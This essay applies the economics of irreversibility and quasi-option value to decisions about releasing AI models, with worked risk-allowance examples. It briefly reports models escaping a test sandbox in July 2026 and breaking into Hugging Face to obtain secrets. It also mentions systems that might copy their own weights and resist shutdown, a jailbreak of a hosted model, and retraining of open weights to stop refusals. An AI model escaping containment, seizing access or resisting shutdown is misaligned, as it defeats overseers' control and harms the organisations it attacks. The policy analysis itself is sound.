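# Irreversibility and quasi-option value in decisions to accept catastrophic AI risk

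## The decision: use part of a limited risk allowance now, or keep it

Quasi-option value, a term from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to use new information later if nobody takes an irreversible step now. A step is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would involve losses nobody would accept. Economists developed the idea in 1974 for forests and roads, but it applies to any choice where one option rules out the others while relevant information is still arriving. Releasing a powerful AI model may be such a choice. Many researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. A decision-maker who takes this seriously and still wants the technology must decide how much of that risk to accept and when.

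In this example, which uses invented numbers, a regulator (or a developer) will accept a total of 1 percentage point of catastrophe probability over the next twelve months. A company has finished a model, and the best estimate is that releasing it carries a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe. If the regulator approves the release today, it has 0.6 points left for everything else that year. If it refuses, it keeps the full point, but whatever good the model would have done in the meantime is lost. The results of a further test will arrive in three months.

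### The terms, with numbers

The 1 percentage point is a *risk allowance*, the total probability of AI catastrophe that a decision-maker is prepared to accept over a stated period. Each release uses part of it even if nothing goes wrong, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely still took a risk. When the probabilities are this small, the combined risk is close to their sum. Two independent releases with risks of 0.4 and 0.6 percent have a combined risk of 0.9976 percent.

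A *hazard* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Gan (2026) converts hazards to probabilities in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's chance applies only if the earlier months passed safely. By the same formula, the regulator's 1 percentage point over twelve months corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.0008 a month.

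Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also distinguishes two kinds of hazard. State hazard builds up for every month that a model of a given capability is in the world. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. A pause therefore stops step hazard, but state hazard from existing models keeps building up, so a regulator that refuses every new release for three months still uses some of its allowance. The example omits this continuing use, but a real allowance would have to include it.

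The 0.4 percent is an *expected value*, which is an average weighted by probabilities. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden flaw, and release carries a 3.1 percent chance of catastrophe if the flaw exists and a 0.1 percent chance if it doesn't. The average is 0.1 × 3.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.4 percent.

That 10 percent is the regulator's *prior belief*, its estimate before new evidence. Its *posterior belief* is the estimate it should hold after seeing that evidence. Suppose 80 percent of flawed models and 10 percent of sound ones fail the coming test.

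| | Chance of this result | Belief that the model is flawed | Chance of catastrophe on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | – | 10% | 0.40% |
| Model passes | 83% | 2.4% | 0.17% |
| Model fails | 17% | 47% | 1.5% |

This one release would use more than the entire allowance if the model fails the test, and less than half of the original 0.4 percent estimate if it passes. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.4 percent because testing a model does not make it safer. The test is useful because the regulator can respond differently to a pass and a fail, but a regulator that has already approved the release may no longer have that choice.

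### Has anyone set such an allowance?

The nearest published proposal is in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and drafts policy. The paper offers four tentative options for slowing American AI companies down. Three restrict what companies do with their computing power and models: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety work, and a limit on which models may help with AI research. The fourth restricts risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would hold it under a ceiling, for example "less than 1% existential risk per month". Lifland and colleagues think this is the best regime if the government can run it well. They also think it needs the most preparation and suffers most from an incompetent or malicious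 government, because the estimates are subjective.

The cap is a monthly rate, not a total. A company at the ceiling for a year reaches the 11 percent in Gan's calculation. The cap also applies to each company separately, so three companies at the ceiling, with independent risks, would together reach about 30 percent in that year. A plain monthly rate also gives companies no reason to save, because taking less risk in March doesn't let them take more in April. The choice between using some of the allowance now and keeping it arises only if the cap is a total.

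The cap would still bind, even though it looks generous when summed over a year. Gan fits one scenario to the AI Futures Project's own judgments, with a cap close to 1 percent a month. In that scenario, the final model's hazard without added protection is about 57 times the cap.

No government or laboratory is known to have adopted a figure of this kind. The evidence on laboratories is fairly good up to the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria and found that none expresses its risk tolerance as severity combined with probability. A few specify only severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not make clear what probability of such harm it would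 accept. xAI sets a misuse threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets none for loss of control. Companies may have revised these policies since. There is no comparable survey of governments, so the evidence is weaker for them.

The recent political proposals are no more precise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes a passage in which Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", but the passage gives no probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

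Laboratories mostly use capability thresholds, which require stated safeguards once a model can do some dangerous thing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast these with the numerical limits used in older industries. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An allowance of 1 point a year is 1 in 100, a hundred times the British upper limit, for a harm that could be far worse than a reactor accident. The 1 point in the example is therefore an illustration, not a recommendation.

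Some companies measure risk only against a baseline, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the baseline can shift, so that each release seems to add little risk while the total grows unnoticed. After an expert meeting on risk tiers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) noted that discussion tends to focus on each company's own procedures, although society accepts the combined risk from all of them. A risk allowance can limit that combined risk only if all companies share the same allowance.

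A harder objection is that nobody may be able to work out a number like the 0.4 percent. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues on the AI Futures Project's own blog that there is no mature science of AI risk assessment yet. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and he expects that assessors under commercial pressure would end up approving dangerous models. He is criticizing schemes that let a company proceed once auditors accept its safety argument, but the objection applies to any rule that needs a probability. It is a strong reason to distrust a precise figure, especially one that happens to fit under the limit, but a weaker reason to have no figure at all. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that states no tolerance still sets one through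 the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders then have trouble checking it.

### The argument of 1974

Two papers from 1974, one American and one French, presented the same idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area. They criticized studies of environmental damage for treating an uncertain quantity as if it were known, and showed that in certain important cases the uncertainty itself lowers the net benefit of development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces each unknown with its average will choose the irreversible option more often than is best, even if the planner isn't averse to risk and cares only about expected value.

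*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, shows why with a simplified two-period example. A government can clear a forest for farmland or preserve it. It knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, which could be a great deal if the trees hold valuable genetic material and rather little otherwise. The usual method averages the forest's two possible values, compares the result with the value of the crops, and makes a permanent choice. This overlooks a third option, which is to preserve the forest for one period, learn its value, and then clear it if that value proves low. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later. Clearing now is therefore justified only if it is better on average than both preserving the forest permanently and waiting to decide.

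The result needs three ingredients: uncertainty, a step that nobody can undo, and information still to come. Take away any one and it disappears.

Without uncertainty, the regulator would learn nothing by waiting. If the regulator knew that the model was sound, release would use 0.1 points whether it happened today or in three months, and no test could change the decision.

Suppose instead that the step were reversible because the company could recall every copy of the model and undo every effect. The regulator could then approve today and withdraw the approval after a failed test. The three months of exposure might still be reason enough to refuse, but the regulator would give up none of its later choices by approving. Quasi-option value is the value of keeping those choices by waiting, so here it would be zero.

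The third ingredient is the easiest to take for granted. The OECD chapter concludes that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance. In that case, the regulator would return in three months to the same decision with the same 10 percent. Any new information must also be able to change what the regulator does. With a worse test, 12 percent of flawed models and 10 percent of sound ones might fail. A pass would then put the chance of catastrophe at 0.39 percent and a fail at 0.45 percent. A regulator willing to approve at 0.40 percent would very likely approve at either, and so has no reason to wait for the result.

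Even with all three present, the stronger claim that using less of the allowance today is best (the *irreversibility effect*) holds only under further conditions.

### Learning by waiting and learning by release

In the forest example, people learn by leaving the trees standing. With AI, they can learn in two ways, one of which favors using part of the risk allowance now and the other keeping it.

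*Learning by waiting* is information that arrives with time and research, whether or not anyone releases the model. Examples are the regulator's three-month test and work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (seeing what happens inside a model) and testing. Gan attributes to Amodei the argument that slower progress could give this work an extra year or two. *Learning by release* is information that arrives only if people use the model, and it arrives faster the more widely they use it. Examples are what the public tries to do with the model and how it behaves when customers connect it to software that no tester thought of.

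Whether the third ingredient is present depends on this distinction. If the regulator can learn what it needs by waiting, keeping the allowance may be worthwhile. If it can learn this only from release, the 10 percent will still be 10 percent in three months or three years, and the regulator will have learned nothing by waiting. Westover, who wants AI progress to slow down, concedes something close to this, arguing that rules that only block dangerous deployments discourage companies from releasing models to outsiders or trying them on tasks where they might misbehave. People may then know less about what the best systems can do and feel safer than they are. In practice, both kinds of learning happen, since hired testers find some of a model's faults before release and the public finds others.

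### The order of the steps

The decision goes in the following order, partly because an early answer can make the later steps unnecessary.

1. Work out what the release would make irreversible. If the company could truly take the model back, the case for keeping the allowance mostly lapses here.
2. Estimate what waiting would teach, and whether it would do so before the later decision falls due.
3. From that estimate, calculate what it is worth to keep the allowance, and set the result against the good the model would have done in the meantime.
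4. Check whether the prospect of learning really favours using less now. Sometimes it favours using more.
5. Count what delay itself makes irreversible, since a refusal can close off choices too.
6. Decide whether the missing knowledge comes only from release. If so, the live question is how small a release would supply it.
7. Write the answer down as a rule, with the evidence that would change it, before there is a finished model and a company pressing for approval.

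## Working out what a release makes irreversible

People debating AI releases call three things irreversible: the catastrophe, the spread of the model, and the use of the allowance. These don't always occur together. A hosted model can permanently use up part of the allowance without spreading, and a published model can spread permanently without causing a catastrophe. The regulator has to separate them before it can tell what it couldn't undo after approving a release.

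### The catastrophe, the model and the allowance

A catastrophe is irreversible if humanity could never recover from it, and not every catastrophe would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats irreversibility as the conditional probability of permanent loss given a catastrophe. If a release has a 0.4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and half of such catastrophes would be permanent, the chance that it causes a permanent one is 0.2 percent. The paper also requires anyone who calls a loss permanent to explain why no realistic route to recovery would remain.

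A permanent catastrophe is worse than a temporary one, which is a reason to allow only a small risk of it. But the 1974 argument is about choices that nobody can undo, and a regulator that fears a permanent catastrophe may still be able to reverse its approval next month.

Whether a company can withdraw a model depends on who holds its weights (the trained parameters) or something made from them. The weights are a computer file. While the file stays on the company's machines, the company can switch the model off, however many customers it has. Once strangers have copies, nobody can collect them all.

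The allowance works differently, because the release uses it month by month. A model with a hazard of 0.05 percentage points a month would use about 0.6 points in twelve months. If the regulator has it withdrawn after four months, it has used about 0.2 points, and the other 0.4 are free for something else. The 0.2 points can't be recovered, even if nothing went wrong.

If a limit on catastrophic risk resets after each release that causes no catastrophe, it limits the risk of each release but not the total risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) imagines that OpenAI accepts a 2 percent chance of human extinction from releasing GPT-5. The same reasoning would then allow 2 percent for GPT-6, for GPT-7 and for every rival's model, and after a few dozen releases (35 if the risks are independent), humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

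The regulator learns little if a release ends without a catastrophe. In the earlier example, the probability it assigns to the hidden flaw should fall only from 10 percent to 9.7 percent, because even a flawed model would probably not have caused a catastrophe.

### Which hazard a withdrawal stops

Withdrawing a model avoids the risk of the remaining months only where that risk builds up over time. In Gan's terms, withdrawal ends the state hazard of having the model in the world, but it can't undo the step hazard of having advanced to a stronger model.

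Suppose that advancing to the new model used 0.1 points of step hazard, and that each month of release uses another 0.05 points. A full year of release then brings the total to 0.7 points, while withdrawing the model after four months keeps it to 0.3. Refusing the release would not recover the first 0.1 points, because the company had already trained the model when it asked for approval.

A regulator that wants to avoid step hazard therefore has to decide before training. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reaches the same conclusion by considering enforcement. He points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, while the finished model can run on a few. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to find the training run than the finished model in use.

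Withdrawing a model can also reduce state hazard by less than it appears to. If the company's own staff keep using the model after customers lose access, part of the hazard continues. Customers will also turn to other models, which have hazards of their own. The net reduction is the original hazard minus the part that continues and the hazard added by customers' use of other models.

### What each form of release leaves behind

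There are four common forms of release, from the easiest to take back to the hardest.

| Form of release | What the company can withdraw | How fast | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use on its own computers | Hours | Saved copies, stolen weights, later models that this one helped to build |
| Selected testers | Testers' accounts, but not weights it has handed over | Hours for accounts | The same, plus whatever testers copied or learned |
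| Hosted service | Every customer's access | Hours to a day | The same, plus imitations trained on outputs and users' dependence |
| Open weights | Its own hosting and future updates | Never, for copies already downloaded | Every copy and every altered version |

**Internal use** also draws on the allowance, as it did in a July 2026 incident that involved no customers. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated computing environment. According to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, the models got out through a flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for secret information that would help them in the test.

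The company can quickly stop using the model internally, but it would struggle to prove that it had. Training spreads many copies of a model over many chips and saves more along the way. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He grades developing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, the same grade he gives to releasing one. His test is demanding because it requires that rival governments could confirm that every copy was gone. A regulator that trusts the company needs less proof, but it still can't rule out that someone stole a copy before the deletion.

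Internal use can also have lasting effects through the next model. If a company uses a flawed model to help build its successor, switching off the flawed model doesn't remove what it contributed. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and is building computing systems that protect weights better against theft.

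A release to **selected testers** is easier or harder to reverse depending on what they receive. If they use the model through the company's servers, the company can close their accounts. If they receive the weights, the company has to rely on their promises. Barnett thinks that authorities might still stop the spread from a limited group, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Some proposals would give selected defenders a model before the general public gets it, so that they can prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models such a scheme but leaves out leaks from the recipients, so its results are probably too favorable to the scheme on this point.

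**A hosted service** is the form of release for which there is a real recall to study. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company announced the same day that it was removing both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

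Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what led to the order and how the models returned. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and says it stops this technique in over 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 returned in stages, beginning with US organizations that the government had approved on June 26.

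The case is good evidence that a company can withdraw a hosted model from all its customers within about a day and bring it back in a changed form, but weaker evidence that withdrawal would prevent a catastrophe. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the recall may have removed very little danger. The recall also came only three days after release, and the company still objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow finding. After three years, hospitals, banks and government offices might rely on the model, and the objection would be much harder to dismiss. Barnett grades society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, not almost impossible. A regulator could still order the withdrawal but might not be willing to accept the disruption, which would make the release irreversible in practice.

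Customers also keep what the model has already given them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a study of actions taken by AI agents, notes that people may still know what a public message said after it is deleted. The same is true of a model's answers, and a competitor can collect enough of them to train an imitation, a practice known as distillation. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. Even if the accusation is true, the size of the effect is uncertain. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was at the center of the dispute in July, and Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says that nobody knows how much of its ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

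Future models may also make hosted services harder to withdraw. Closing customer accounts works only if the model runs nowhere except where the company put it. Barnett discusses systems that could copy their own weights to new servers and resist attempts to shut them down. Switching off the company's own computers might not be enough to stop such a system.

A company that releases **open weights** can withdraw almost nothing afterward. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed the release of its first open-weight model in years. The first delay, in June, followed an unexpected research result (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, 2025). The second was about safety. On July 11, a few days before the new release date, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because "once weights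 are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). His colleague Aidan Clark also said that OpenAI would not be able to retire this model (The Decoder, 2025). The company released it on August 5 as gpt-oss.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that attackers could retrain the published model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI staff therefore simulated such an attack before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained the model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

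On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model did worse overall than o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below its threshold for "High" capability. On a set of outside biology tests, it did about as well as o3. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained version did not reach the High threshold in either field. Outside experts who reviewed the method made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent.

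This is a better test for an irreversible release than trying out the model as published, because it measures what other people could turn the model into. But it relies on the methods of August 2025. If someone finds a better way to retrain the model in 2027, they can apply it to copies already released. Wallace and colleagues also did not retrain the model for AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold there.

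The assessment of OpenAI's open model gave extra weight to what the model would add to the tools attackers already had, because OpenAI couldn't intervene after release. That is a sensible way to measure one release, but each new open model raises the baseline against which the next is measured, a problem Ziosi and colleagues warn about.

### When withdrawal might fail

The table still treats reversibility too coarsely. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, argues that reversibility is a matter of degree, which depends on how far an action's effects would fade if people stopped causing them and how far people could actively undo them. He adds that delay can also close off options. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, likewise separates cheap, reversible patches to AI products from costlier changes that are harder to undo.

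The objection is right, and it applies even to open weights. Downloaded copies last indefinitely, but once others have published an equally capable model, the world is in much the same position as if the first company had never released its own. The release mainly affects the time before then, and a yes-or-no answer to "Can we take it back?" doesn't capture that.

A probability of failed withdrawal handles most of it. Call this probability *f*. If the monthly hazard is *h*, the company withdraws the model after *t* of *T* months, and the full hazard continues whenever withdrawal fails, the expected use of the allowance is

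*h* × [*t* + *f* × (*T* − *t*)].

With 0.05 points a month and withdrawal after four of twelve months, this is 0.2 + 0.4 × *f*. A perfect withdrawal gives 0.2 points, a 10 percent chance of failure gives 0.24, and a 25 percent chance gives 0.3. Open weights have an *f* close to 1, so they use nearly the full 0.6 whatever the regulator decides in month four. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman use a similar probability in their model of how fast to adopt a risky technology.

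The same sum can include partial failures. The remaining hazard may be lower if a single group of thieves uses a stolen model far less than the public did. It may be higher if they strip out the model's safeguards. If the stolen copy is twice as dangerous per month as the hosted service was, a 10 percent chance of failure gives 0.28 points instead of 0.24.

The average value of *f* can mislead, though, because withdrawal is most likely to fail for the models that most need it. Thieves want the most capable model, and a model with goals of its own may copy itself before anyone switches it off. Suppose that the model has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw, and that its hazard is 0.41 points a month if it is flawed and 0.01 if it is sound. The average is still 0.05. Suppose also that withdrawal fails 60 percent of the time for a flawed model and 5 percent of the time for a sound one. The average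 chance of failure is then 10.5 percent, which the formula turns into 0.24 points. But nearly all the hazard belongs to the flawed model, which usually stays in circulation. Working out the two cases separately gives

0.2 + 8 × (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01) = 0.40 points,

so the withdrawal saves only half of what it appeared to save.

The sum also leaves out the risk that a copied model continues to pose after month twelve. If its hazard stays at 0.05 points a month, the model will use 0.6 points of the following year's allowance even if the regulator approves nothing new. The hazard may fall as defenses improve and better models replace this one, or rise as people find new ways to alter the model.

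Nobody has measured *f*, but Commey's model gives a rough idea of how quickly it might grow. The model assumes that sophisticated adversaries need about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute for a restricted model, which implies a 27 percent chance that they have one after four months and 61 percent after a year. These figures rest on that assumption, and they include routes unrelated to the release, such as independent development. For *f*, the regulator should count only what the release adds, such as imitation or theft that wider access makes easier. Barnett warns that people may recognize a point of no return only after they have passed it, so there is reason to lean towards higher values of *f*.

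The regulator often doesn't need an exact figure for *f*. If it is prepared to let this release use 0.3 points, and the danger is the same whether or not withdrawal works, it needs good reason to believe that *f* is below 25 percent. It might find such a reason for a hosted model with well-protected weights, but it can't for open weights, so there it should count the full 0.6 points on the day it approves the release.

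## Calculating what it is worth to keep the allowance

To decide whether to use points on a release, the regulator needs to know how many points the release would use, what the release would bring, what else the regulator could do with those points, and how much better its choice would be if it waited until it knew more. The regulator can use the 1974 argument to calculate the gain from choosing later with better information.

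### The two-period model

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) give a compact version of the model in *Option Value*, using notation that Hanemann worked out in 1983. In their model, a decision-maker has to choose when, if ever, to develop a tract of wild land. The model also applies to AI if we replace developing the land with releasing an AI system.

There are two periods, the coming year and all the time after it. The regulator can approve the release in the first period, in the second, or never. If it approves in the first, the model is also out in the second, because nobody can take it back. The regulator knows the effects of a release in the first period, but the effects in the second depend on an unknown, θ, such as whether the model has a hidden flaw.

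Let B₁(1) be the benefit in the first period if the model is out, and B₁(0) the benefit if it isn't. B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) are the corresponding amounts for the second period. Each amount is net of harms and in today's terms, so a benefit that arrives later counts for somewhat less. E means an average weighted by probabilities, and max means the largest of the amounts in the brackets. The regulator has three values to compare:

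- Release now: *R* = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- Keep the choice but ignore future information: *K* = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}
- Keep the choice and plan to use future information: *L* = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

*K* and *L* are calculated from the same amounts and differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. A regulator that ignores future information averages over θ today and chooses the option that is best on average. A regulator that plans to use the information will choose after it has learned θ, so today it can expect the average value of the best choice for each θ. Releasing now has the same value for both regulators, because information that arrives after an irreversible release can't change the decision.

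Quasi-option value is *L* − *K*. The net value of waiting is *L* − *R*, and the regulator should wait if it is positive.

Fisher and Hanemann assume that the information arrives whether or not the decision-maker takes the irreversible step, and they call this assumption very important. Their formulas therefore apply to learning by waiting, and they would mislead a regulator that could learn about θ only by releasing the model.

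### Example 1: an allowance that covers one release

A regulator has enough allowance left for only one more release. Today's model is worth 60, in whatever units the regulator uses to measure benefit, if the company releases it now, and 50 if it comes out next year. Next year there will also be a newer model, which will be worth 100 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6. Either model would use up the remaining allowance, so approving today's model now rules out the newer one.

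| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release today's model now | – | 60 |
| Keep the allowance, ignore future information | the larger of 50 and 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 | 52 |
| Keep the allowance, use future information | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 | 70 |

A regulator that ignores future information compares 60 with 52 and approves today's model. But if it waits a year, it can see how good the newer model is before choosing. If the newer model is worth 100, the regulator will approve it. If it's worth only 20, the regulator can approve today's model a year late, for a value of 50. The expected value of waiting is therefore 70. Quasi-option value is 70 − 52 = 18, and the net value of waiting is 70 − 60 = 10.

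Neither model in this example is known to be more dangerous than the other. Using the allowance is the irreversible step, and waiting is best because a better use may appear.

The result depends heavily on the fallback. If today's model would be worthless in a year, perhaps because competitors had overtaken it, the regulator would approve the newer model whether it turned out to be worth 100 or 20. Waiting would then be worth 52 with or without learning, so quasi-option value would be zero and the regulator should release today's model now. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is best only if today's model will still be worth more than about 33 next year.

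A wider spread makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the newer model will be worth either 130 or nothing, with the same probabilities as before. Its average is still 52, so comparing averages would show no difference between the two cases. But waiting with learning is now worth 82, because the regulator benefits from the better outcome and never has to accept the worse one.

Quasi-option value is also larger when the later options are closer in expected value. A regulator that must fix next year's plan now can choose the newer model or today's. If it chooses the newer one, learning lets it switch back if that model disappoints, which gains 30 with a probability of 0.6, or 18 on average. If it chooses today's, learning lets it switch if the newer model is excellent, which gains 50 with a probability of 0.4, or 20 on average. The newer model is the better plan without learning, so learning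 adds 18. If the chance of an excellent model were 0.9, the regulator would be nearly sure to want the newer model anyway, and learning would add only 3.

### Why averages lead to too many irreversible steps

In Example 1, waiting was worth more to the regulator that used information than to the one that ignored it, and it can never be worth less. A regulator that learns θ first can still follow the plan that is best on average, and will depart from it only to do better. So *L* is at least as large as *K*, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. Because *R* is the same for both regulators, if releasing now beats waiting with learning, it also beats waiting without learning, but the reverse doesn't hold.

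This is the reasoning behind Henry's result: planning with averages leads to too many irreversible steps, never to too few.

None of this depends on risk aversion. Economists also use the term "option value" for an older idea, which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. His option value is an extra amount, above a good's expected value, for keeping the good available when future demand or supply is uncertain. Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that later research traced Weisbrod's option value to risk aversion, whereas Arrow and Fisher derived theirs for a risk-neutral decision-maker. A risk-averse regulator can give the worst outcomes more weight in B₁ and B₂, and the argument still holds.

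This mistake is common. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have replaced uncertain benefits with averages. People may do better in a simple experiment. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, report strong support for Henry's prediction that someone who expects more information will take a less irreversible position today, although their subjects were not officials under pressure from a company to grant approval.

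Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the possible size of the error with a partly hypothetical example, a remote mountain area in Mexico where a search in the 1970s turned up a wild perennial relative of corn. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at about $3.1 billion and of preserving it at about $0.76 billion. Although these averages favored development by four to one, quasi-option value was about $0.33 billion. Immediate development was therefore justified only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. An analyst who used only the averages would have developed the land for any first-period advantage.

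Fisher and Hanemann prove the result only for a choice between full development and none. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some conclusions about option value change when the decision-maker can choose any level in between. Henry's result therefore applies directly to a regulator that must approve or refuse, but it doesn't determine how much of the allowance to use when the regulator can choose the amount.

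### Example 2: a model that may be dangerous

Here the uncertainty is about the model itself, which has a 0.1 chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 20 in the first period. In the second period, it gains 100 if the model is safe and loses 600 if it is dangerous. Keeping the model unreleased gains nothing.

The 20 is already net of any losses in the first period. If a year of use is expected to bring benefits of 26 and harm of 6, the regulator shouldn't subtract the 6 again from the 20. The minus 600 is an average too, since a dangerous model won't necessarily cause a catastrophe. Leaving the model's benefits aside, a 3 percent chance of a loss of 20,000 would give that figure.

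Releasing now is worth 20 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 50.

If the regulator waits and learns nothing, it will face the same odds in the second period. Release will still look worthwhile on average, at 90 − 60 = 30, so the regulator will approve it then. Waiting will only have lost it the first period's 20.

With learning, the result depends on the *detection probability*, *q*, which is the chance that the regulator recognizes a dangerous model as dangerous before the later decision. If it does, it refuses the release and avoids the loss of 600. The chance that the model is dangerous and escapes detection is 0.1 × (1 − *q*), so waiting is worth

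90 − 0.1 × (1 − *q*) × 600 = 30 + 60*q*.

Waiting is worth 30 + 60*q*, where 60*q* is the quasi-option value, the part that depends on learning. Releasing now is worth 50, so waiting is better if *q* is more than one third.

A quicker way to the same answer is to compare what the irreversible step gains in the first period with quasi-option value. By waiting, the regulator gives up 20 for certain in return for a chance *q* of avoiding an expected loss of 60, so it should wait if 60*q* is more than 20. Fisher and Hanemann derive this shortcut for any case in which the irreversible step would still look best on average in the second period.

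The answer is sensitive to both the 0.1 and the 600, and nobody will know either with any precision. The table shows how large *q* must be for waiting to be best, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Loss of 300 | Loss of 600 | Loss of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release now, whatever *q* is | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.33 | Don't release now, whatever *q* is | Don't release now, whatever *q* is |

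At a 5 percent chance and a loss of 300, even a perfect test would avoid an expected loss of only 15, which is less than the 20 lost by waiting. At a 20 percent chance and a loss of 600, releasing now is worth minus 20, so the regulator should refuse today even if it expects to learn nothing. The prospect of learning more changes the decision only between these extremes.

Better estimates of the harm may therefore matter more than a more refined estimate of the value of waiting. Bulte and colleagues reached a similar view in a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, cited in the OECD chapter. They found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. According to the chapter, there are too few studies to tell whether this is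 generally true.

#### False alarms and partial reversibility

The formula assumes that the regulator never mistakes a safe model for a dangerous one. The test in the opening example caught 80 percent of dangerous models but also failed 10 percent of safe ones. If the regulator refuses every model that fails, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 600 = 69. This is less than the 78 from the same test without false alarms, but still more than the 50 from releasing now.

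With the worse test from the opening example, release would still be worth about 18 on average after a failed result. The regulator would approve the model anyway, so quasi-option value is zero.

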